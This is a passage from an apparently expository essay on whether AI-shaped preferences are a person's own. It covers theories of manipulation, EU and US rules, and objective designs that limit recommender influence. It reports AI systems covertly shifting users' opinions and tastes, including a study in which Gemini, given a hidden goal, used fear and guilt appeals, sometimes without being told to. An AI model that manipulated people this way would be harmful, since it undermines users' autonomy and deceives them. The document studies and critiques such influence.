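Brown applies Frankfurt's ideas to recommender systems. He treats authenticity as having several dimensions, so a person can be more authentic in one way than in another. He concentrates on two: *volitional alignment*, which means acting on the desires one reflectively endorses, and *self-understanding*, which means knowing which desires those are. He imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She works as a lawyer but does not endorse her desire to do so, and until she understands this she can't do much about it.

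Brown argues that current feeds work against volitional alignment by design, because they learn from behaviour, which does not show whether a user endorses what she watches. As evidence that people's behaviour differs from their considered wishes, Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let participants set hard-to-override limits on their own phone use. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. This is good evidence that many people want to use their phones less, but it does not show whether they disown the tastes they acquired while using them.

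But feeds can also help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". Brown thinks she was right to treat these recommendations as a prompt for reflection, much as she might treat a friend's remark.

The risk is that users misread why they were shown something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with material for conservative Muslims. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and reduces contact with her family to resist it. In fact, the software chose the material because of where she lives. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show users which similarities between them they rely on, and to give users more control. He admits these aims can conflict, because a user with complete control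 might never see a suggestion that would have taught her something.

The violinist's feed could have shown her that she had always wanted to work with her hands. Or it could have shown her potters because a studio had opened nearby, and left her to invent a deeper explanation. On Brown's view, her preference is authentic to the extent that she endorses it and is not mistaken about herself. Brown borrows Frankfurt's picture of the self, so his view has the same problem with influences that change what people endorse. The explanations he demands would help by giving her some of the information that Christman's test requires.

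### Being able to turn back

Ammann has proposed a criterion for *legitimate value change* that depends on how the change happens, not on whether the new value is good. By this criterion, a change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he begins to enjoy it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of jazz videos, and a few weeks later is obsessed. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Finley's is somewhere in between, because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to change and the platform may encourage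 compulsive use.

In the pottery class case, the violinist resembles Daniel, although a friend gave her the first push. She was bad at pottery for two months and could have quit after any lesson. In the feed case, she resembles Finley. The chatbot case is harder to classify because she started the conversations and could have changed the subject, but only if she noticed that the chatbot kept returning to it.

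Someone objected to Ammann that people can reasonably accept a change they cannot stop halfway, just as they might cross a hanging bridge on which stopping would be dangerous. If a person's present self and wiser future self would both approve of the change, it may not matter that she can't stop partway. Ammann found this appealing but doubted that anyone knows what the wiser self would approve of, or that there is only one such self. Ammann's criterion will sometimes forbid good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. Ammann accepts this in order to avoid much worse changes.

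That caution seems right for AI systems, because their developers cannot consult anyone's wiser self. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract that makes the same argument, adds that AI should not prevent legitimate changes either. By the same criterion, it would also have been wrong for a feed to show the violinist only concerts for the rest of her life.

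### The verdicts compared

The table applies each account to the woman as described, who is glad of the change and thinks pottery worthwhile.

| Account | Feed | Chatbot | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: she wants the desire to move her | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Watson: she values what she desires | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Reasons-responsive: good reasons could change her mind | Hers if they could | Hers if they could | Hers if they could |
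| Christman: she would not disown it on learning its history | Depends on her reaction | Depends on her reaction | Hers |
| Mele: nothing bypassed her judgement | Probably hers | Probably hers | Hers |
| Elster: it is not sour grapes | Unclear | Not hers if it came from losing hope of improving | Hers |
| Relational: others left her self-trust intact | Probably hers | Not hers if she can no longer decide alone | Hers |
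| Content-based: the want is not servile | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Brown: she endorses it and understands herself | Partly hers if she misreads the feed | Hers if it helped her understand herself | Hers |
| Ammann: she could steer and stop the change | In between | In between | Hers |

On every account, the love of pottery she found in the class is her own, provided that she would still listen to reason. None of the accounts rules out the other two versions entirely, which is some reason to doubt that a preference must be false because software had a part in it. On most of the accounts, a few more facts about the year could change the verdict.

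The main disagreement is over whether the violinist's present endorsement settles the matter. Frankfurt says it does, as did Watson in 1975, although he later saw the difficulty. Christman, Mele and Ammann say it does not, because a sufficiently thorough influence would also produce the endorsement. Their argument is stronger where AI is concerned. If endorsement were enough, a company could meet the standard by making its influence more complete. To meet Ammann's standard, it would have to leave the violinist able to notice what was happening and go back to the orchestra.

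The accounts also differ on who can judge whether a preference is one's own. An interviewer could apply Frankfurt's or Watson's test by talking to the violinist for an hour. To apply Christman's, someone would first have to tell her how the feed or the chatbot had worked, and the company may be the only one that knows. To apply Mele's and Ammann's conditions, someone would have to examine the system itself and what she could have done to resist it. Her own report would be weak evidence of whether those conditions were met, since most of the people who wrote with a biased assistant denied that it had influenced them.

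## When influence counts as manipulation, and what the rules forbid

Regulators can't easily decide whether a preference is a person's own, because that depends on her history and state of mind. They can more easily examine what a company did to her, so most rules on persuasive AI are about manipulation instead. The word covers influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion and that people usually think is wrong, but philosophers disagree about its exact definition. Under some definitions, an ordinary feed optimized for clicks is manipulative, while others can't apply to software at all.

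### Secrecy, trickery, pressure and carelessness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a case in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, but giving her reasons has failed. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. We could reasonably call any of these manipulation, and a good definition should include them without including every ordinary way of influencing people.

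One proposal is that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, with a flashed message making viewers buy a drink without thinking. But Tonya does think about what Irving tells her, even when he nags, so this definition excludes all his tactics. If we loosen it to cover any non-rational influence, it includes too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

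In 2019 work on online technology, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not, and could not easily become, aware of. The Cornell writing assistant fits this definition well, because most users denied that it had influenced them.

Open guilt trips are the main difficulty for this view. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike hides nothing, yet he seems to have manipulated her.

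Klenk adds a case about online advertising. Zaire is an expert in targeted marketing who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk thinks the advertisers have manipulated her. That is less obvious than in Janice's case, because a reminder can also lead someone to reconsider for good reasons.

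He has another argument that depends less on examples. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether a car salesman manipulated a customer would then depend on how alert the customer was, and governments might decide to educate customers instead of restraining salesmen. Defenders could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough, but that wouldn't cover Mike, who doesn't try to hide his. Warnings failed in the Cornell experiments, which is also some reason to doubt that education would work.

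Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. Because the definition includes desires, it could apply directly to influence on what people want. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects that manipulation need not involve trickery, using the example of a man who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he cooked. If he means it, her fear is not a mistake, so he has not tricked her.

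That case suggests that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as force. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this view. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, who could refuse, gives in because refusing would be awkward. But Iago manipulates Othello without pressure when he drops a handkerchief where it will mislead him. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This covers most cases but doesn't explain why one word applies to both. Noggle has more recently argued that both lead people into mistakes, because a person who yields to manipulative pressure acts against her own better judgement.

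Klenk argues that manipulation is a kind of carelessness. Someone manipulates a person if he tries to get her to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method reveals to her any reasons there may be for it. His example is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. She presumably would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had worked.

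The man in his interview suit is a problem for this definition too, because he probably gives no thought to whether the suit reveals a reason to hire him and so seems to count as a manipulator. Klenk can accept this, because he does not define manipulation as wrong and suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly. But a legislature could not simply ban everything his definition covers.

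### Whether software can manipulate

The philosopher Marcia Baron argued that manipulation requires intention, because it sounds odd to apologise for manipulating someone by adding that you didn't mean to. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish two versions of this requirement. The general version is that a manipulator must be capable of having intentions. The specific version adds that the manipulator must have a particular intention, which on Noggle's account is to make someone fall short of a standard. If the general version is right and software can't have intentions, a recommender system can only be a tool, and whether anyone manipulated its users depends on the people behind it.

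Some philosophers require much less for influence to count as manipulation. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan does not consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but this seems to be the purpose of her gifts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparable case in software, where an algorithm tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever increase use the most. The algorithm may settle on tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

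Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that the standard accounts fail here because they presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude. He considers whether the company, its employees or the algorithm could have one. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members, and companies control their public statements too tightly for outsiders to infer much from them. A stated aim of maximising revenue does not show what kind of influence the company hopes to use. The employees may not have intended or even foreseen the effect on users. The claim that an algorithm has intentions is too controversial to support a case against anyone.

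Jessica Pepp and colleagues propose that something is manipulative only if it is there partly because it tends to influence people in a certain way. A friend who happens to suggest a concert when Alice is feeling insecure does not manipulate her, because he would have sent the same message however she felt. A feed that shows her a concert advertisement because insecure people click on it meets this condition. The proposal is close to Carroll and colleagues' idea of an influence incentive and has the same practical difficulty. Graff points out that engineers often cannot explain why a neural network chose what it did, but he doesn't think this should excuse a company from criticism.

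Graff's alternative leaves open whether the influence is manipulation. He holds that if an influence predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, it is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular person's cancer.

Part of the risk is that feeds lead people to act on things that give them no reason to act. A false news story gives no reason to vote for anyone, and neither does an irrational fear that an advertiser has learned to exploit. Training rewards the algorithm for clicks and viewing time, whether or not the user had a good reason to click.

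The other part concerns reasons that are real but disconnected from a person's commitments. Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Her feed shows her photographs of friends at parties until she becomes dissatisfied with staying in, then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. There is nothing wrong with going to a concert, and one evening hardly matters. But if the feed keeps showing her such advertisements when she is in that mood, she will stop spending her evenings as she decided to, and she may eventually question whether she is someone who cares about languages. Graff thinks that telling users why they see an advertisement could help them notice bad reasons. This would help Alice less, since she might agree that she would like to go out more and still never learn French.

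This describes better than the standard definitions do how a feed might gradually change what a person cares about. But once the change is complete, the feed passes the test. In the early months, the pottery clips distracted the violinist from her commitment to practise. By the end of the year, pottery was her commitment, and the clips fit it. Graff's empirical case is also incomplete. His argument requires that people be less autonomous with feeds than without them, but he offers his examples mostly as illustrations and calls the findings on social media and self-esteem somewhat inconclusive.

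Klenk offers a rival answer, on which the influence can still count as manipulation. His definition requires an aim, which a program without aims can't supply, but a company's aim of keeping people watching meets that requirement. Carelessness is also easier to establish than an intention to mislead. If a company scores its recommender only on clicks and viewing time, the system will select whatever increases them, whether or not it shows the user any reason to watch. We can see that from the objective without knowing anyone's private thoughts.

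The two accounts differ when a company's care does not match its results. Suppose a company tries hard to give its users good reasons, but its feed still predictably leaves them unable to stick to their plans. The company does wrong by Graff's standard but does not manipulate by Klenk's. A careless company whose feed poses no risk to anyone's autonomy manipulates by Klenk's standard but does no wrong by Graff's. Graff's standard seems more useful for regulation because we want to protect people's ability to follow their plans, though Klenk's would be much easier to check.

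Perhaps a rule against manipulation does not need a complete definition of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but he still proposes a legal right against manipulation. He thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act takes roughly that approach. Article 5 bans several uses of AI, and the first two bans cover manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both have applied since 2 February 2025, to companies that put such a system on the market and to those that use it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

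| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially | The same |
| Decision | The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes one they would not otherwise have made | No separate test |
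| Harm | Significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely | The same |

A practice must meet every test in its column. The list of means in (a) combines several of the philosophers' definitions. Subliminal techniques are the standard example of bypassing reason, and deceptive techniques are a form of trickery. The Act's preamble adds that people may be aware of a technique and still be unable to control or resist it, so influence does not have to be hidden to count. Item (b) resembles the philosopher Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, in which a manipulator either deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness.

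The word "purposefully" seems to bring back the problem of intention. But the European Commission interprets it loosely in its February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices. It accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended, for example because training on human feedback rewards them. Williams and colleagues found this with simulated users. The reference to the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour also supports the loose reading, since an effect can be unintended.

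The test about decisions is closest to the view that manipulation interferes with reasoning. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, which they describe as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy. Unlike the harm test, none of the five definitions requires harm, so Mike would have manipulated Janice even if her cancelled holiday did her no harm. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the guidelines tell authorities to consider how severe it is, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, conclude that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

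Slow changes of taste may therefore fall outside (a). Suppose the violinist would not have decided to sell her violin if she had never seen the feed. The feed still did not impair her ability to make an *informed* decision, because she knows what the violin is worth, what selling it means and how she wants to spend her evenings. The feed changed what she wants, and the Act's test is only whether she could decide well how to get it. If a chatbot had told her falsely that adult players hardly ever improve, the case against it would be much stronger, because it would have changed a belief.

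Significant harm is just as hard to find. She is happy with her pottery, and only her former self would count the change as a loss. An authority would also need evidence of what she would have done without the feed, which researchers have struggled to establish even with access to millions of users. The test may also allow influence that most people would call manipulative. The chatbot secretly argued about basic income for eight weeks, but it changed opinions so little that significant harm would be hard to show.

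Item (b) suits gradual influence somewhat better. It includes no test of whether a decision was informed, and the preamble's discussion of vulnerable people mentions harms that build up over time. But a lonely adult who grows attached to a chatbot does not obviously belong to any of the groups item (b) protects.

This gap is partly defensible, because a law against every change of taste would also ban an app that taught people to love Brahms. And if a feed left someone with a compulsive habit that damaged her health, she could plausibly claim psychological harm. But the Act seems unable to cover a change that leaves the user content and benefits the company.

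### Rules for interfaces and companions

The Commission proposed a broader rule on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders to run online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act already has similar wording, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer law covers. The new article would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would come with a blacklist of designs that are always unfair, which the Commission could extend, and with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

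Article 10 has no test of significant harm, so it would be easier to break than the AI Act's ban. It might also cover the habits that feeds encourage, because the Commission's 2021 guidance on current consumer law counts continuing to scroll through a feed as a decision that a company can unfairly distort. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that the proposal would also let users turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling. That would help users who already wish they scrolled less, but those whose feeds have left them content with the habit would have no reason to turn the features off.

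The proposal is narrower on personalised advertising. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertisements that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising covers only minors and the use of sensitive data, such as health data. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the Act would protect people well from AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the Act, which would apply a year after entering into force.

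Another proposal, the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission put forward on 17 September 2026, deals with attachment. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that providers of AI companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would also cover general-purpose chatbots. Roeingh argues that the AI Act's ban was not written with such relationships in mind, and that this proposal regulates how a chatbot interacts with children as well as what it tells them.

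A provider could break this rule without deceiving a child or distorting any particular decision, because the rule concerns what the child comes to want. Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company can test for a harm that may take months to appear. Kirk and colleagues' weekly measurements of attachment suggest a way to test for this, but their participants were adults, and a company might reasonably hesitate to run the same experiment on children. The proposed rule would not protect adults such as those Chen and Hiniker interviewed.

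In the United States, the states were the first to restrict companion chatbots. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, lists laws in California, New York and Connecticut. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companions to tell users regularly that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break every three hours. It also lets people who suffer an injury sue the operator without waiting for a regulator to act.

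These laws respond mainly to deception and the danger of suicide. An earlier draft of the Californian law would also have barred AI companions from giving unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep coming back, but legislators removed that ban. Disclosure protects people who think they are talking to a human, but it is unlikely to do much about attachment, since the people in Kirk and colleagues' experiment grew attached even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

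### Thresholds for the most capable models

The rules described so far apply to products. Separate documents address how people could misuse the most capable models, and the companies take different approaches in them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act.

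Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds at which the company has to consider stronger safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

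OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI planned instead to address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This makes some sense, because the effect of a persuasive model depends heavily on who uses it and for what. But a usage policy can't trigger extra safeguards before release, as a capability threshold can, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that leading models are more persuasive than champion debaters.

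The code and Google DeepMind's threshold both refer to beliefs and behaviour, but not to what people want or value. Both also concern large-scale harm. A chatbot that made millions of users slightly fonder of its company's products, or less interested in their friends, would probably not come near either threshold.

### Counting manipulative messages

Most persuasion experiments measure how far opinions move, which does not show whether the AI manipulated anyone. Benchmarks such as *CogManip* (2026) test for manipulative behaviour over several turns of conversation. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured both in the same study. They argue that the process of manipulation is harmful because it undermines people's ability to reason, and that its outcome may also be harmful.

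The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. The AI had a hidden instruction to favour one side. For some participants, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. For others, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. A third group read cards that leaned towards one side instead of talking to an AI.

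Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, pressure to conform and invented urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the AI had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal and no such instructions. The most common tactics were appeals to fear and guilt, and attacks on other groups.

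How often the AI used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it persuaded. On public policy, both versions of the AI generally influenced people more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions, although one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. On investments, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them. On supplements, it was better at reversing people's choices, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Effects in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests only on Americans could misjudge how its AI affects users elsewhere.

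A threshold based only on how far a model moves opinions could miss a model that manipulates often but not very effectively, while one based only on manipulative tactics could miss a model that persuades people with many factual claims, some of them false.

The count also depends on how manipulation is defined. An appeal to fear may be fair if the policy is dangerous, and by Noggle's standard it is manipulative only if the speaker thinks the fear is unwarranted. A program that searches for fearful language can't determine whether the fear is warranted or whether the speaker thinks it is. Both versions of the AI also hid a goal from the participants. If manipulation is hidden influence, arguably every conversation was manipulative, and the difference between 8.8 and 30.3 per cent measures something other than manipulation.

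The researchers gave the model a side to argue for, so the study does not establish how often it manipulates people who simply ask it for help. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research for relying mostly on simulations or debates, when covert manipulation is most likely to occur on a large scale in everyday, open-ended questions. Akbulut and colleagues also did not set out to measure lasting changes in what people want. The choice of supplement came closest, since participants rated which of the two they preferred. But one supplement worked better and the other had fewer side effects, so a person could switch to the more effective one after hearing that its side effects were mild, while still caring as much as before about sleeping well and avoiding grogginess.

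## Limits on influence built into a system's objective

A law against manipulation can do little about a feed that changes what someone wants and leaves her content with the change. Designers could try to prevent such changes in advance by writing the system's objective so that it doesn't reward them. Carroll and colleagues examined four ways of doing this in a 2024 paper. Each either still rewards some unwanted influence or permits the system to do almost nothing.

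### Keeping to the course without the system

Designers could have the system's actions judged by the preferences the person would have had without it. For each step, they work out how likely each mental state θ would have been if the system had always done nothing, and weight that state's scores accordingly. The system then maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | idle) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

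If a system is scored by the preferences a person would have had without its influence, it can't raise its score by changing what the person wants. Unlike scoring by the person's initial preferences, this also allows for changes that come with growing up. If a teenager would have tired of a band by the age of twenty anyway, keeping him keen on it wouldn't raise the system's score.

It fails with Derek for the same reason that judging by his initial preferences does. Without help he would go on longing to be a poet, so the outcome is still judged by that longing, and the assistant makes him a miserable poet.

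It can also trap Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. Left alone, he would recover after one step. A system that plans only once shows him one more conspiracy theory, because he still wants it at the first step, and then stops. But if the system makes a new plan at every step, Bob is still a conspiracy theorist when each plan starts, and he never recovers.

A stricter version forbids any departure from the natural course. The system maximises the person's satisfaction at each moment, but it may use only policies π for which

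P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | idle)

Pleasing people is much safer if the system isn't allowed to influence who they become. This rule protects both Bob and Derek. But in Bob's example every action except doing nothing changes him, so the system could never act. Real feeds have a similar problem, since almost any video changes its viewer a little. Tutors and therapy chatbots do too, because they are useful only if they change people.

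### Choosing one version of the person

If one version of the person sees things clearly, designers could use that version's preferences to evaluate every step. They would choose its mental state, θ*, in advance, and the system would maximise Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*).

Choosing θ* is difficult. Many people would trust the original Bob over the converted one. But in Diana's case, they would trust the energetic Diana, who wants her AI trainer to nudge her, over the tired one. Because the two cases have identical scores, designers would have to make this moral judgement themselves. Even a sensible choice can go wrong. If the designers decide that the ambitious Derek is the real one, the assistant will turn him into the unhappy poet.

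Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a benevolent AI should do what people would want if they were wiser. The AI would thus be guided by the judgment of wiser people who do not exist yet. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this doesn't help Fred by handing him box A, because although he decided on box A, his *volition*, what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, is box B.

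Fred's case is easy because he is only mistaken about the boxes. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to predict what we would want if we "thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for desires that converge.

These further conditions could change a person's values as well as her beliefs, and the changes might depend on what came first. Ten more years among fine musicians might lead the violinist back to music for good, while ten years among potters might lead her to settle on pottery. She also couldn't check the AI's prediction, because she will never meet the person it is about. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that no real system could bring such an ideal self about. An AI that acted on this self's behalf might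 overrule everyone who actually exists.

### Acting only when every version agrees

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing among the versions. Write V(π; θ) for the total score that a person in mental state θ would expect to give policy π. The system may use π only if

V(π; θ) ≥ V(idle; θ) for every mental state θ the system could bring about.

The first condition, which Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*, allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person thinks the result is at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must choose one that no other such policy improves on for one version of the person without making another version worse off.

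A man called Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. He would prefer cooking if he became a cook and teaching if he became a teacher, but he thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome and would still think so in either career. The system may therefore encourage him towards either one. It has no principled way to choose between them, so it could end up picking his profession arbitrarily.

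The rule also never compares one version's points with another's. In the earlier example of a person who became a more generous scorer after a push, both versions of the person wanted the system to leave them alone, and this rule forbids the push.

With Bob, however, it permits nothing. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories on k of H steps. The original Bob gives 10 for each step without them and −100 for each step with them, so his total is 10(H − k) − 100k, or 10H − 110k. The converted Bob's total is −100(H − k) + 100k, or −100H + 200k. Over ten steps, this gives:

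| Steps with conspiracy theories | Original Bob's total | Converted Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −1,000 |
| 1 | −10 | −800 |
| 10 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

The original Bob is worse off with even one conspiracy theory than with none, so only inaction passes. That seems right for Bob, but by the same reasoning, Diana's trainer could never nudge her.

The converted Bob rates inaction at −1,000, but his objection has no effect because the rule requires everyone's agreement only for actions, not for doing nothing. The rule also becomes stricter as systems become more capable, because each new mental state that a chatbot could induce adds another version of the person with a veto, even if nobody would want to become that version. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule on similar grounds, arguing that in real settings it would probably often recommend inaction.

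### Predicting a feed's influence and penalising it

All of these objectives require knowing how a person would change under different policies. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had earlier tried to estimate this for feeds in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), so that a company could see how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. They also penalised influence instead of forbidding it.

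Their method starts from records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what those people chose. A neural network learns to infer, from each user's history, the preferences that explain her next choice. The designers then run the new recommender on simulated users. The recommender offers some items, the network predicts what the user will choose and what she will then prefer, and the cycle repeats. The designers must assume a rule that connects choices with preferences, such as that people are more likely to pick what they like more.

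A predicted shift may be good or bad. Carroll and colleagues did not try to define the bad ones, and instead picked two reference points that they considered fairly safe. These were the user's preferences at the start, and the preferences she would have developed with a feed of random items. At each step, the recommender is rewarded with

r(now) + ν₁ × r(start) + ν₂ × r(random feed)

Each r is the value of the item the user picks, judged by her present preferences, her initial ones, or those she would have had with the random feed. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count. The recommender therefore does best with items that she would like under all three sets of preferences.

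The researchers tested this on simulated users, who interacted with a recommender for ten steps. They built the simulation so that users with certain tastes chose more predictably and so produced more reward. A recommender that planned ahead could therefore increase its reward by moving everyone towards those tastes. The table shows the results for recommenders that planned ahead, with the three terms weighted equally in the penalised version.

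| Value of what users chose, judged by | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Their preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, users ended up choosing things that, on average, they would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but it would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

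The penalised recommender's higher scores in the last two rows are unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to raise them. The method's success when the recommender learned only from the network's predictions, as it would have to in practice, is more impressive. The recommender then scored 5.61 by users' initial preferences and 4.43 by those under the random feed. But the network overestimated the unpenalised recommender's three scores, predicting a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on these estimates would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated how far the worse one was from its users' earlier preferences.

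These results all come from simulation, because checking the method required knowing users' true preferences, which nobody can observe directly in a real person. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues still listed studying influence incentives with real human data as future work. A test on real users would also have the same problem as the experiments on feeds, because viewing records alone don't show whether a person's tastes changed or the available content did.

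### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit on how much of the change in a person's preferences may come from the system. Let π₀ be a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. The influence at step t is the distance d between the preferences we would expect under the system's policy and those we would expect under the baseline:

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The system may pursue the person's well-being in any way that keeps the sum of all the Δₜ within a limit B and each Δₜ within a limit δ.

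Suppose we could measure the violinist's interest in pottery from 0 to 100. She starts at 9, and without a personalised feed her interest would grow by one point a month. We set δ at 10 points and B at 50, and compare two feeds over six months, one that raises her interest gradually and one that raises it all at once.

| Month | Baseline | Gradual feed | Gap | Sudden feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
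| 1 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 19 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 15 | 4 | 20 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 21 | 9 |
| 4 | 13 | 21 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| 5 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 23 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 27 | 12 | 24 | 9 |
| Total | | | 42 | | 54 |

In month six, the gradual feed exceeds the limit on a single gap, and the sudden feed exceeds the limit on the total. Both feeds are therefore inadmissible over six months but would pass over five.

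*Constructive Alignment* presents δ as a limit on speed, but the formula only limits how far she is from the baseline at any moment. That is why the sudden feed could double her interest in one month without exceeding the limit. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much the gap can grow from one month to the next. A cap of 3 points would rule out the sudden feed in the first month and allow the gradual one, whose gap grows by only 2 points a month.

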